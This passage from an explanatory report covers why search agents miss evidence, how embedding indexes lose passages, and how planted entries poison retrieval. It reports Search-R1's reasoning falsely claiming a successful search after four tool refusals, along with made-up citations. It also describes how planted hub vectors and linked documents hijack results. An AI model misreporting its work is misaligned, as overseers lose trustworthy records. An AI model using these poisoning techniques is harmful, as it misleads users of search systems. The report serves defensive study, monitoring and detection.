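| Reranker, 5% target | 26 / 39% | 4 / 6% | 29 / 32% |
| Reranker, 10% target | 46 / 61% | 8 / 11% | 45 / 45% |
| Language-model judge | 61 / 71% | 28 / 34% | 54 / 57% |
| Perfect detector | 100 / 100% | 0 / 0% | 91 / 97% |

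For an agent that responds to refusals, abstention rises roughly in line with the share of holes the detector catches, so a developer can estimate how much a better detector would help before building it. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, however, even a perfect detector changes little.

The share of refusals that are justified also depends on how common misses are. Suppose the shop's index lacks the answer to 100 of every 1,000 questions, and the detectors perform as they did on Natural Questions. The reranker with the 10% target would correctly refuse 46 questions and wrongly refuse about 74, so only 38% of its refusals would be right. The language-model judge would correctly refuse 61 and wrongly refuse about 256, so 19% of its refusals would be right.

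A false refusal does not always lose a correct answer, since the agent might have answered wrongly anyway. With the language-model judge, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one point. Haiku 4.5 had more correct answers to lose, and its accuracy fell from 54% to 45% on HotpotQA.

### Noticing useless results without acting on it

An agent might not need a detector if it could judge the passages for itself. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested this by replacing search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. After each search, they asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful or useless, so that the question could not influence the agent itself. The models rated the unrelated paragraphs useless 97% to 100% of the time. When the result came from the right page but the key facts had been removed, the figure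 was still 76% to 97%.

The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of steps. Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, but when the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right from what it already knew. Putting the stopping rule in the prompt helped only partly. Enforcing it worked, using a program around the model that allowed only an answer after five useless results.

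This experiment rewarded agents for answering from memory after a miss, whereas Chandradevan and colleagues wanted them to abstain. Together, the results suggest that models can often recognise a useless passage when asked about it directly, but do not reliably act on that judgement. Neither experiment covers the shop's case well, because the 30-day rule looks useful and an agent asked to judge it would probably say so.

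A search tool can even make agents less likely to decline to answer. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that have no proper answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. Adding search lowered the share of correct refusals for nine of the ten models, and the best score with search was 42.9%. These questions differ from cases where a search misses an existing answer, because no index could have answered them, but both require an agent to be willing to stop.

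### Memories that stay in the store

Many agents save notes from earlier conversations and search them later. If a support agent's search misses a customer's earlier complaint about the same headphones, the agent will treat the fault as new.

*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an agent's stored information its search can retrieve. The study simulated 50 users, each with 31 hidden facts such as skills, preferences and past events. An agent helped each user with 31 everyday tasks, each meant to bring out one fact without asking for it. A language model then tried to reconstruct the facts from everything in the memory store, and separately from the five memories that the system's search returned for each fact. Another model scored the reconstructions from 0 to 1.

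Three memory systems scored between 0.61 and 0.62 with the full store and between 0.47 and 0.54 with search. One of them, Mem0, recovered 961 of 1,550 facts with the full store and 628 with search. Scores for preferences about how the user liked to receive help fell only slightly with search (from 0.77 to 0.74 in Mem0). Scores for past events were low even with the full store and fell further with search (from 0.42 to 0.24).

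None of this affected the agents' apparent performance. They completed about 99.9% of the tasks, as did an agent with no memory. Ma and colleagues deliberately chose easy tasks, so harder ones might reveal more. They also searched with one fixed, fairly abstract query per fact, and an agent working on a specific problem might write a better one.

### Passages the agent never opens

Some search tools return short snippets, and the agent has to open a passage to read the rest. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) found that agents often skip this step. GPT-5 mini, set to minimal reasoning, answered without opening any passage on 215 of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, 261 of 1,000 from a second set, and 617 of 1,000 from MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four linked facts.

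Roh and Han reran these questions with a rule that rejected any answer until the agent had opened a passage. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 percentage points on these questions, and by 3 to 9 points over all the questions, including those where the agent already read something. Pasting the top passage into the context without the agent asking for it worked less well, and on the second set it lowered accuracy by 7 points.

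More thinking did not reliably fix the problem. When Roh and Han let Gemini 2.5 Flash think longer, it answered without reading more often, by 6 to 43 percentage points, and its accuracy fell. GPT-5 mini did read more reliably at medium reasoning effort, but the rule then did not help and sometimes did harm. These are cheap models from 2025, and stronger ones may read more consistently. But the problem had not disappeared by August 2026. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a run in which the search results included three of the four relevant web pages. The agent opened none of them and named the Faisal Mosque, when the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid.

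### Facts the agent never asks for

An agent asked who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper, should answer Helen Pitts Douglass, the wife of Frederick Douglass. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent can instead settle on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches to look into Nell's marriage. It never searches for the right passages, even though they are in the index.

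Wei and colleagues distinguish two kinds of missed evidence. Evidence is unreachable if no query would make the retriever return it, and unasked if a suitable query exists but the agent never sent it. Unreachable evidence includes passages that the geometry of embeddings keeps out of the top results. Both kinds look the same in the search record, which shows only that the passage was not returned.

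To estimate how much of the problem lay with the agent, the researchers gave it a checklist of the sub-questions it still had to answer and left the retriever and the documents unchanged. Any previously missed passage that the agent then found must have been reachable all along. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the number of wrong answers with a missing passage fell from 382 to 234 with one embedder and from 383 to 274 with another. The drop is only a rough guide to how many misses occurred because the agent never searched for the passage, since the two versions of the agent did not fail on the same questions.

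Finding more evidence barely reduced the number of wrong answers, which fell from 551 to 533 with the first embedder. The agent more often marked a sub-question as done too early, reasoned badly from the passages it had, or gave up. The language model in this experiment, GPT-4o mini, is old, but newer agents have trouble with queries too. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), missing evidence accounted for 52% to 64% of the errors made by five of the six agents. The paper attributes this to the agents' queries rather than the retriever they shared.

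A company that sees many missing passages might therefore buy a better embedder when it needs a better way to track open questions, or make the opposite mistake.

### What a monitor can see

Companies increasingly use a second language model to monitor an agent. These monitors commonly review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) includes ordinary mistakes, along with unauthorised actions, among the things that monitoring should detect.

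A monitor that reads only the reasoning and the answer can catch some search failures, because agents often write that a result is irrelevant before searching again. For three of the four open models they tested, Zhang and colleagues found that a keyword search of this reasoning worked almost as well as asking the model for a judgment, but the fourth model rarely wrote its judgments down.

But the reasoning can also be a false record of what happened. A monitor that read only Search-R1's reasoning would see a successful search, although the tool had refused four times. Comparing the reasoning with the tool's responses would expose this, as well as the made-up links and citations that *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) lists among the failures of search agents. It could also help to spot answers that come from memory after a string of useless searches. An agent that answers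 without reading is even easier to catch, because the log of tool calls shows that it never opened a passage.

The tool's responses alone don't reveal an unreported miss. The shop's mistaken refusal agrees with every passage the agent received, so a monitor that read them all would find nothing wrong. To discover that the search missed the exception for defective goods, someone would have to search the collection independently or test the search with planted documents.

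## Why do some documents never come back from an embedding index?

Wei and colleagues called evidence unreachable if no query would make the retriever return it. Taken literally, this is rare for a single passage. Suppose an index scales every embedding to length 1 and compares the query with all of them. A query with the same embedding as the passage on defective goods would have the highest possible similarity to it, so the passage would come first unless another had an identical embedding. (An index rebuild that changes the scaling can remove this guarantee.)

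In practice, a passage can still be missing from every result, either because real questions never produce an embedding close enough to it or because a fast search skips it. There are also limits on which passages can come back together, though researchers disagree about how much they matter.

### Which sets of documents can come back together

To answer the customer with the headphones, the shop's agent needs both the 30-day rule and the exception for defective goods. Other questions need other combinations. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions an embedding needs (how many numbers it contains) if every possible set of k documents out of n is to be the top-k for some query. They also required a gap in the scores, so that noise and rounding could not change the result. Each document in the set must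 score at least 2γ above each document outside it, where γ is the margin. They proved that the number of dimensions, d, must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof counts how many queries fit into the space. Take two different sets, whose queries have embeddings u and w. Let a be the embedding of a document in the first set but not the second, and b the embedding of a document in the second but not the first. For query u, a scores at least 2γ above b, and for query w, b scores at least 2γ above a. Adding the two inequalities gives (u − w)·(a − b) ≥ 4γ. Since all embeddings have length 1, a and b are at most 2 apart, so u and w are at least 2γ apart.

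The balls of radius γ around the C(n, k) queries do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d. The small balls' total volume cannot exceed the large ball's, so C(n, k) × γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d. Dividing by γ^d and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

Weller and colleagues treat a margin of 0.1 as roughly typical of real embedders. A million documents contain about 2.8 × 10^53 sets of ten. The natural logarithm of that number is 123.1, and the natural logarithm of 11 (1 + 1/0.1) is 2.4. Dividing the first by the second gives 51.3, so the embeddings need at least 52 dimensions. For sets of 1,000, they need at least 3,296. The table gives the minimum for other sizes at the same margin.

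| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

The bottom right of the table is less alarming than it looks, because the two right-hand columns assume a gap that no embedder could achieve with any number of dimensions. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed in *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that when n is much larger than k, the largest possible gap is about 1/√k. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, which is impossible once k exceeds about 25. For k = 1,000, the largest possible gap is about 0.03. Putting that gap into the theorem gives a minimum of about 1,900 dimensions for a million documents, compared with roughly 4,096 in the largest embeddings used in research.

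The shop is far from these limits. By the formula, it needs at least 9 dimensions to put any pair of its 50,000 passages on top with a margin of 0.1, and its embedder has about 1,000. The shop also doesn't need the pair to be on top. Its index returns 100 passages, so the two it needs could rank 40th and 90th and still reach the reranker. The theorem doesn't cover searches that can return other passages along with the pair.

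### How many dimensions are enough

A lower bound doesn't show how many dimensions are enough. A 1985 result implies that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of k documents from a collection of any size, provided the gap in score between those documents and the rest can be arbitrarily small. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue that dimension alone cannot explain why embedders fail. The result has little practical value on its own, because for sets of ten out of a million documents the known construction guarantees a gap of only about 10^−126, which ordinary rounding would erase.

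*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, where the gap must be as large as possible. It proves that embeddings can come close to the largest possible gap with a number of dimensions proportional to k × log n, where n is the size of the collection. It also proves that no method can achieve large gaps with far fewer dimensions. For a fixed k, the required number of dimensions therefore grows only logarithmically with the size of the collection.

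These theorems do not conflict. Weller and colleagues' bound also grows logarithmically with the number of documents, as the k = 10 column shows, where each tenfold increase in documents adds about ten dimensions. They emphasized how steeply the number of dimensions needed rises with the size of the sets, while Bangachev and colleagues emphasized its slow rise with the size of the collection. The newer result is stronger because it shows that suitable embeddings exist. However, engineers can't use it to choose the number of dimensions, since the constants in the proof are far too large to be useful for a million documents.

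The experiments disagree about how many dimensions are needed to make every pair of documents retrievable. Weller and colleagues also ran a test without an embedder, adjusting the numbers in the query and document embeddings directly. They added documents until the method failed, repeated this for different dimensions, and estimated by extrapolation that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for about 4 million documents and 4,096 for about 250 million. Bangachev and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a different training objective, sigmoid loss, and needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The extrapolated limits therefore seem to come mostly from the training objective.

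### A simple test that embedders fail

Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT dataset to test whether real embedders have trouble with many combinations of documents. Each of its 50,000 documents names a person and lists fewer than 50 things that person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza. Each of 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two people do. All the correct answers come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so nearly every pair is the answer to some query.

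The questions need no reasoning, but embedders did very badly on them. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, reports the share of correct documents that each system placed in its top 100. Promptriever, the instruction-following retriever from BehnamGhader and colleagues' experiment, found 19%, GritLM, another large embedder, found 16%, and Google's Gemini embedder found about 10%. BM25, which only matches words, found nearly 90%. GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, found 65%. Multi-vector models keep a separate embedding for each token, match each query token to the most similar document token, and add up the similarities.

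In a small version of the test with only the 46 relevant documents, E5-Mistral, an embedder with 4,096 dimensions, placed 68% of the correct documents in its top 10 and 85% in its top 20. Random ordering would place 22% in the top 10 and 43% in the top 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that received all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, answered every question correctly.

Switching to keyword search would not solve the problem for everyone. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for a Qwen3 embedder. The shop's customers would have this problem whenever they wrote "broken" and the word in the passage was "defective".

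### Is the problem geometry or learning?

The small version of LIMIT is strong evidence against a purely geometric explanation. When Weller and colleagues adjusted its embeddings directly, 12 dimensions were enough to answer every query. E5-Mistral has more than 300 times as many and still failed, so its failure was not due to having too few dimensions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that these failures suggest other weaknesses. Their theorem proves that some combinations are impossible in a given dimension, but it doesn't show that any combination in LIMIT is impossible for current embedders.

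Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, tested the two explanations on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They embedded the documents and kept those embeddings fixed. For each query, they used the known answers to calculate a query embedding that ranked the correct documents as high as possible. On nearly every dataset, these ideal embeddings found at least 95% of the correct documents. Embeddings that real models produced from the query's words rarely found more than 50%, and often less than 25%.

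For most queries, a good position exists but the model does not find it. Extra training helped mainly with the queries it included. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions share few words with their answers, a trained Qwen3 embedder found 98% of the correct documents for its training queries and 25% for new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for the rest, although every document it needed had appeared in training. A multi-vector model with similar training found 99.8%.

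The 95% figure is less reassuring than it looks because Wikum and colleagues needed the answers to find the ideal positions, and there may be no practical way to find them from the query alone. They also constructed an artificial task in which a small neural network could turn every query into the right embedding, but any method that uses only averages over the training data would need an exponential number of steps to learn that network. A method that can use individual examples solves the same task quickly. The proof therefore shows that learning can be the obstacle, but it doesn't establish that this happens with ordinary documents.

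Geometry can still be a serious obstacle for other kinds of query. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studies queries with several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, such as a search for a jacket that is waterproof or insulated, and also red or blue. The paper constructs a family of such tasks for which the required number of dimensions grows exponentially with the number of conditions, even without a minimum gap. Multi-vector representations of moderate size can handle the same tasks. The 2k + 1 result still holds, but k is enormous because each query in this family has so many relevant documents.

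Agarwal and colleagues also built a shopping benchmark from such queries. On it, multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as ordinary embedders before extra training and about twice as high after it. On LIMIT, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues say that extra training closes much of the gap. Wikum and colleagues' 6.8% result suggests otherwise, so it remains unclear how much training can improve results on LIMIT.

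Larger embeddings are at best a partial remedy. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained two families of embedders with many different dimensions. On searches similar to the training data, adding dimensions kept improving the results, but by smaller and smaller amounts. On some unfamiliar tasks, it made the results worse. This fits the view that adding dimensions does not by itself teach a model to use them.

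### Names that embedders miss

A good benchmark score does not show which subjects an embedder tends to miss. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for such blind spots among entities, which are named things such as people, places and works. They drew 7 million entities at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept those with an English Wikipedia page. Wikidata links related entities, such as a church and Romanesque architecture.

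For each of a target entity's links, the researchers embedded the first paragraph about the related entity as the query. They then ranked the target's first paragraph against 799 paragraphs about entities with no direct link to the query. The target's Retrieval Probability Score is the share of its links for which its paragraph ranked in the top 50.

Random ranking would give an average score of 50/800, or about 0.06. Contriever, an older embedder, averaged about 0.11. That average is not a success rate for everyday searches, because a Wikidata link is a loose kind of relevance and few people search for a church using a paragraph about architecture. The differences between entities are more informative than the average. Contriever retrieved some entities for most of their links and others for almost none, and the two groups tended to occupy different regions of the embedding space.

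This pattern lets a developer estimate the risk before building an index. Taghavi and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each of eight embedders to predict an entity's score from its embedding alone. The correlation between predicted and measured scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. With the scores divided into low, middle and high bands, the models predicted the right band 66% to 80% of the time. The 80% figure, for Contriever, overstates its model's accuracy because most of Contriever's entities were in the low band. When the three bands are weighted equally, that model's accuracy is only half.

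ARGUS, a proposed remedy, adds explanations to documents before indexing. It finds the names in each document, predicts a score for each name, and flags those below 0.3. For each flagged name, it looks up two opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and indexes extra copies of the document, each with a paragraph attached. Another version has a language model write a single expanded copy.

Taghavi and colleagues measured the gain with nDCG, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as relevant documents rank nearer the top. Attaching paragraphs raised the score by an average of 3.4 points for the top five results and 4.5 points for the top ten, across the eight embedders and three benchmarks. Scores often remained low, and the embedder BGE-M3, for example, rose from 11.0 to 15.9 on BRIGHT. The language-model version was less reliable and lowered one embedder's score on ImpliRet, a benchmark where the link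 between question and document is only implied.

Having more text in the index explains little of the gain. On ImpliRet, attaching random Wikipedia paragraphs raised BGE-M3's score only from 21.1 to 21.7, while explaining the flagged names raised it to 36.2. The contribution of the predictions is less clear. Explaining every name gave 31.4 in one of the paper's comparisons and 33.5 in another. ARGUS also flagged 77% of the names in ImpliRet and 95% of those in BRIGHT for this embedder, so it barely reduced the number of names to explain. The method would be harder for a shop to use, because Wikipedia doesn't explain its product codes or internal policy names.

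### What approximate search adds

Even if the embedder puts a question right next to the passage that answers it, an approximate search may not find the passage. HNSW, a widely used graph index, follows links from a fixed entry point and stops when its list of the best candidates no longer improves. According to *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), one cause of missed passages is that the candidates for a passage's links may all lie in roughly the same direction. For a query in another direction, no link leads closer, so the search stops even though better passages exist. *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (2026) reports that HNSW can even return fewer than the k results requested.

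Other indexes divide the passages into clusters and search only the clusters whose centres are nearest to the query. They miss a passage that is close to the query if its cluster is not one of those searched. In both designs, a wider search usually finds more of the true neighbours but takes longer.

A wider search does not help if no link leads to the passage. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) showed how this happens in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*. Suppose the only link to the passage on defective goods comes from an old returns notice. When the shop replaces the notice, the index reuses the old notice's place and chooses new links for its neighbours, and the only link to the passage can disappear. The passage is still in storage and has links to other passages, but unless it is an entry point, no search can reach it, even if the query has exactly the same embedding.

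Xiao and colleagues deleted and reinserted a random 5% of a standard test collection 3,000 times. By the end, between 3% and 4% of the items were unreachable, and recall had fallen by about 3%. This is equivalent to replacing every item about 150 times, so a collection that rarely changes would lose far fewer. Rebuilding the index restores the links. Xiao and colleagues also proposed a second, smaller index for lost items, which they find by querying the main index for every item and checking which are missing.

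Compression can also cause misses. Developers often save memory and time by rounding the numbers in embeddings or in the embedder itself, which is called quantization. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) found that rounded models returned a different top result for 14% to 46% of queries, even when their classification accuracy had not changed. The top result is certain to stay first only if its score leads the second result's by more than twice the largest rounding error, and contrastive training does not ensure such a lead.

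Heavy rounding does lose useful passages, although a different top result is not necessarily a worse one. In *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026), an embedder placed a relevant passage in the top five for 70% of 300 questions at full precision, but for only 60% with two bits for each number.

### What an average recall score hides

Developers usually choose and tune an approximate index by its average recall over a set of test queries. *Towards Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two indexes, ScaNN and DiskANN, on questions from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset. Both had an average recall of 0.9 for the top ten, but DiskANN found none of the ten true neighbours for 4.8% of the queries, compared with about 0.9% for ScaNN.

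Agents that search repeatedly are more exposed to such failures. If each search had an independent 4.8% chance of finding none of the true neighbours, an agent that searched five times would have a 22% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.952^5). The failures also affect answers. In a question-answering test, ScaNN led to the same accuracy as DiskANN, although its average recall was lower (0.90 versus 0.96).

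Wang and colleagues propose reporting the share of queries whose recall reaches a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, that share is 99.1% for ScaNN and 95.2% for DiskANN. Some newer indexes limit how often a query may fall short of its recall target. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) reports that this can slow search. On 100 million items, with one processor thread and queries similar to the stored data, a tuned HNSW index was 4.8 times as fast as the guaranteed method at a recall target of 0.99, and 19 times as fast at 0.9. The guarantee slowed search little or not at all for unusual queries with high targets, which the tuned indexes often missed.

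Measures calculated per query can still miss a lost document. Suppose 1,500 of the shop's 50,000 passages (3%), scattered evenly through the collection, have become unreachable. If the search made no other mistakes, average recall would be about 0.97, which most developers would consider excellent. Almost every query would also have high recall, since it would lose only a few of its 100 passages. But recall for each of the 1,500 passages would be zero. If one of them was the exception for defective goods, every customer who needed it would get the wrong answer.

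The same can happen to a whole subject. If one question in 1,000 concerns defective goods and the search fails on all of them, average recall falls by at most 0.001. A test set of a few hundred questions may not contain any such questions. If the embedder places the relevant passages far from customers' questions, recall will not fall at all, because it is measured against an exact search over the same embeddings, which would miss those passages too.

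Counting how often each document is returned reveals these gaps. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) describes a measure called retrievability, the number of test queries that return a given document within the top c results. Researchers often summarise a collection's counts with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every document is returned equally often and 1 if a single document is returned for every query and the others never are.

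The list of passages with a count of zero would be more useful to the shop than the coefficient. Some would be on the list only because no test query concerned them, so someone would have to write a question for each passage and search again. The passages with the highest counts would include any hubs, which come back for many unrelated queries.

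## How can a few planted entries take over search results?

A hub in the shop's index may be harmless, such as a general help page that touches on every subject, or someone may have added it so that it would come up for every question. Security researchers use the term corpus poisoning for adding entries to a searched collection so that a system retrieves and acts on them.

An attacker can sometimes plant entries without breaking in. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, point out that products routinely index public wikis, forum posts, user uploads and support tickets, all of which outsiders can write. If the shop's agent searches old support tickets, any customer can add an entry by sending a complaint.

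### Being retrieved and being believed

Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, set out two conditions for a successful attack. The search must return a planted entry, and the entry must then sway the language model. The chance of success on a given question is therefore

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(swayed | retrieved)

In one test, the search returned at least one planted document for 72.5% of questions. In 40.7% of those cases the answer did what the attacker wanted, so the attack succeeded on 29.5% of all questions.

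Safety training can lower only the second factor. The first depends on the retriever's similarity score, which doesn't reflect who wrote a passage or whether it is true. The same is true of a planted tool description in a tool index.

The first factor also affects the second, because every planted entry takes a place from a genuine passage. When Chen and colleagues planted 40 documents in a collection of 500,000, they filled all five places for 35.4% of questions. The attack succeeded more often when planted documents held more of the places. A model can't detect a contradiction between two passages if it receives only one of them.

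Attackers face a trade-off between getting planted documents retrieved and getting them to sway the answer. In one variant, the retriever returned planted documents for 88.2% of questions, but they swayed only 23.4% of the resulting answers. This variant succeeded on 20.6% of questions, fewer than the version whose documents were retrieved less often.

### Why the centre of a collection is close to everything

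Embeddings with many dimensions produce hubs even when nobody plants them, and a simplified model shows why. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of two parts. One part, of size 0.7, points in a direction that all the embeddings share. The other points in a random direction that differs for each embedding. The shared part is realistic, since embedders tend to crowd all texts into a narrow cone.

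The similarity between a question and an unrelated passage is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, plus or minus a random amount from the individual parts. With 1,000 dimensions, that amount is typically about 0.016, because the many small agreements and disagreements nearly cancel out. Among 50,000 unrelated passages, a score of about 0.54 is enough to reach the top 100, and the best passage scores only about 0.56.

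A planted entry could lie entirely in the shared direction, at the centre of the collection. Its similarity to every question would be 0.7 × 1, or 0.70, so it would always rank above all 50,000 unrelated passages, even though it has nothing to do with any of the questions.

A natural hub is a milder case. If an ordinary passage happens to have a shared part of 0.8, its average similarity to a question is 0.56, which puts it in the top 100 for about 96% of questions. With 10 dimensions, the random amounts would be about ten times as large. A passage would then need a similarity of about 0.9 to reach the top 100, so neither the natural hub nor the centre would stand out.

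A passage about the question can still outrank an entry at the centre, because it shares some of the question's individual direction. Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, observed this effect with a planted hub. When the collection had no documents on the subject, the search returned the hub for every query. When it had the full set, the search returned the hub for 9% of queries. The shop is therefore most exposed on subjects that its documents barely cover.

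Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, proved a more general result for embeddings that follow a normal distribution. With high probability, the centre is closer to a typical entry than any other entry is, provided that no single direction dominates and that the effective dimension

d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

is large enough compared with log n. Here n is the number of entries, Σ is their covariance matrix, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The effective dimension measures how many directions the embeddings vary in substantially. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, a collection must grow enormously before its entries fill the space and the centre loses its advantage.

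Li and colleagues apply the theorem to a million entries, using the measured covariance of a 768-dimensional embedder. The effective dimension is about 590, much larger than the natural logarithm of a million, which is about 14. A typical entry is closer to the centre than to any other entry, with a squared distance of at most 1.70 to the centre and at least 1.83 to any other entry.

Real embeddings clump together more than the theorem assumes. In a collection of 100,000 real passages, only 39% to 66% were closer to the overall centre than to any other passage. The centres of small clusters, with about 100 passages each, were closest for more than 84% of passages by ordinary distance and more than 74% by cosine similarity. The pattern was nearly the same for separate questions that weren't used to locate the centres. Real documents seldom lie near these centres, so a planted entry there has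 little competition.

### Planted vectors at the centres

Li and colleagues planted vectors near the cluster centres, equal in number to 1% of the collection, in tests with three embedders and three collections of 100,000 passages. With exact search, planted vectors filled between 58% and 95% of the places in the top ten. In the test that reached the most questions, at least one planted vector was returned for 99.85% of questions, and planted vectors filled 93.7% of the places.

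These figures cover only the first condition, because Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if one planted vector reaches the top ten, regardless of what the model does with it. When they attacked a complete question-answering system, its score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue.

On larger collections, with millions of passages, planted vectors filled 53% to 77% of the top ten results, and on one with 138 million they filled 64%. On older kinds of data with only 96 to 128 dimensions, they filled 11% to 26%, which fits the geometric explanation.

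The attack requires extensive access to the database. Planting 1% of the entries means adding 500 to the shop's 50,000 passages, or about 1.4 million to a collection of 138 million. With a tenth as many planted vectors, the share on the larger collections fell to between 15% and 41%. The attacker must also write vectors directly into the database instead of submitting text for the product to embed, which someone with stolen database credentials could do but a customer submitting a complaint could not.

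An attacker doesn't need a full copy of the collection. One with a copy of a tenth of the HotpotQA collection still took 62% of the places. On two of the three collections, an attacker with no copy, only a set of questions from elsewhere, did better than one with a full copy.

The attacker chooses the vector first and attaches a text afterwards, so the text can look innocent, and a filter that reads it is unlikely to catch it. But the vector then probably doesn't match its text. Li and colleagues note that re-embedding the whole collection with a new model removes the planted vectors, though this is too expensive for most operators to do often. A spot check with the existing embedder would be much cheaper. If 1% of the entries are planted, a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and re-embedding its text should usually expose the mismatch.

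### Planted documents and graph indexes

Most attackers can plant only text. Much of the work on planted documents stems from *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which used them to make a system give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. *AgentPoison* (2024) extended the idea to agents' stored memories.

Later tests showed how much the early results depended on the attacker knowing the question and on the collection being small. Chen and colleagues retested PoisonedRAG and found that the search always returned its planted documents for the questions they were written for. For other questions on the same topic, it returned at least one of them 90.8% of the time in a collection of 10,000 documents, but only 9.6% of the time in one of 100,000. The larger collection had more genuine documents that could take the same places in the results.

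An HNSW index can also limit an attack, because its search can miss a planted document just as it can miss the exception for defective goods. Chen and colleagues tested another attack, Topic-FlipRAG, on the questions it was designed for. The attack's retrieval rate was 8.6 percentage points lower with HNSW than with exact search at 500,000 documents, and 17.4 points lower at a million. Experiments that use only exact search can therefore overstate the danger to a large product that uses HNSW.

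They can also miss attacks that exploit the graph. Chen and colleagues designed one in which the planted documents are related to each other, so the index links them and a search that reaches one tends to find more. They planted 60 documents among 2 million from Wikipedia, or 0.003% of the collection. The search returned at least one planted document for 74% of new questions on the topic, and 31% of all answers promoted what the attacker had chosen. With real users' questions, the figures were 61% and 26%.

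This attacker could only publish text that the system might later index, and did not know the embedder, the questions or the index settings. That is far less access than Li and colleagues assumed, but the attack has a narrower reach. Each set of documents covered a single topic, and the questions all asked for advice or recommendations. Llama 3.1-8B, which wrote the answers, is small and old, so a current model might be harder to influence.

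To isolate the effect of the graph, Chen and colleagues compared the full attack with a version without the documents meant to tie the others together. With exact search, the two versions differed by less than one percentage point. With a graph search that kept only a short list of candidates, the full attack with 40 documents reached 65.9% of questions, while the reduced version reached 56.3%. The advantage nearly vanished when the search kept a long list.

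However, a longer list made the attack as a whole more successful. For the set of 60 documents, retrieval rose from 68.5% to 73.8% as the list grew from 16 candidates to 128. A developer who widens the search to avoid missing genuine passages will also find more planted ones.

The type of index made less difference to Li and colleagues' attack, whose results stayed fairly close to those with exact search under all practical settings. A graph search may miss 60 planted documents among 2 million, but it can hardly miss planted entries that make up one in every hundred.

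### Scanning the index for hubs

An operator can also use retrievability counts to look for planted hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes HubScan, a free scanner that runs about 10,000 queries and counts how often each entry reaches the top 20, giving more weight to higher places. It then measures how far each count lies from the median, because a few extreme hubs would distort an average. The scanner also gives a higher score to entries that appear in results for unrelated subjects, or that keep appearing when it changes the queries slightly.

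Habler and colleagues report that HubScan found 90% of planted hubs at an alert budget of 0.2%, where the alert budget is the share of entries that someone is willing to review by hand. This figure comes from two image collections, each with about 5,000 entries and ten planted hubs. The ten most suspicious entries included nine of the hubs, and the top twenty included all ten. In a collection of financial text, the top five entries were the five planted hubs.

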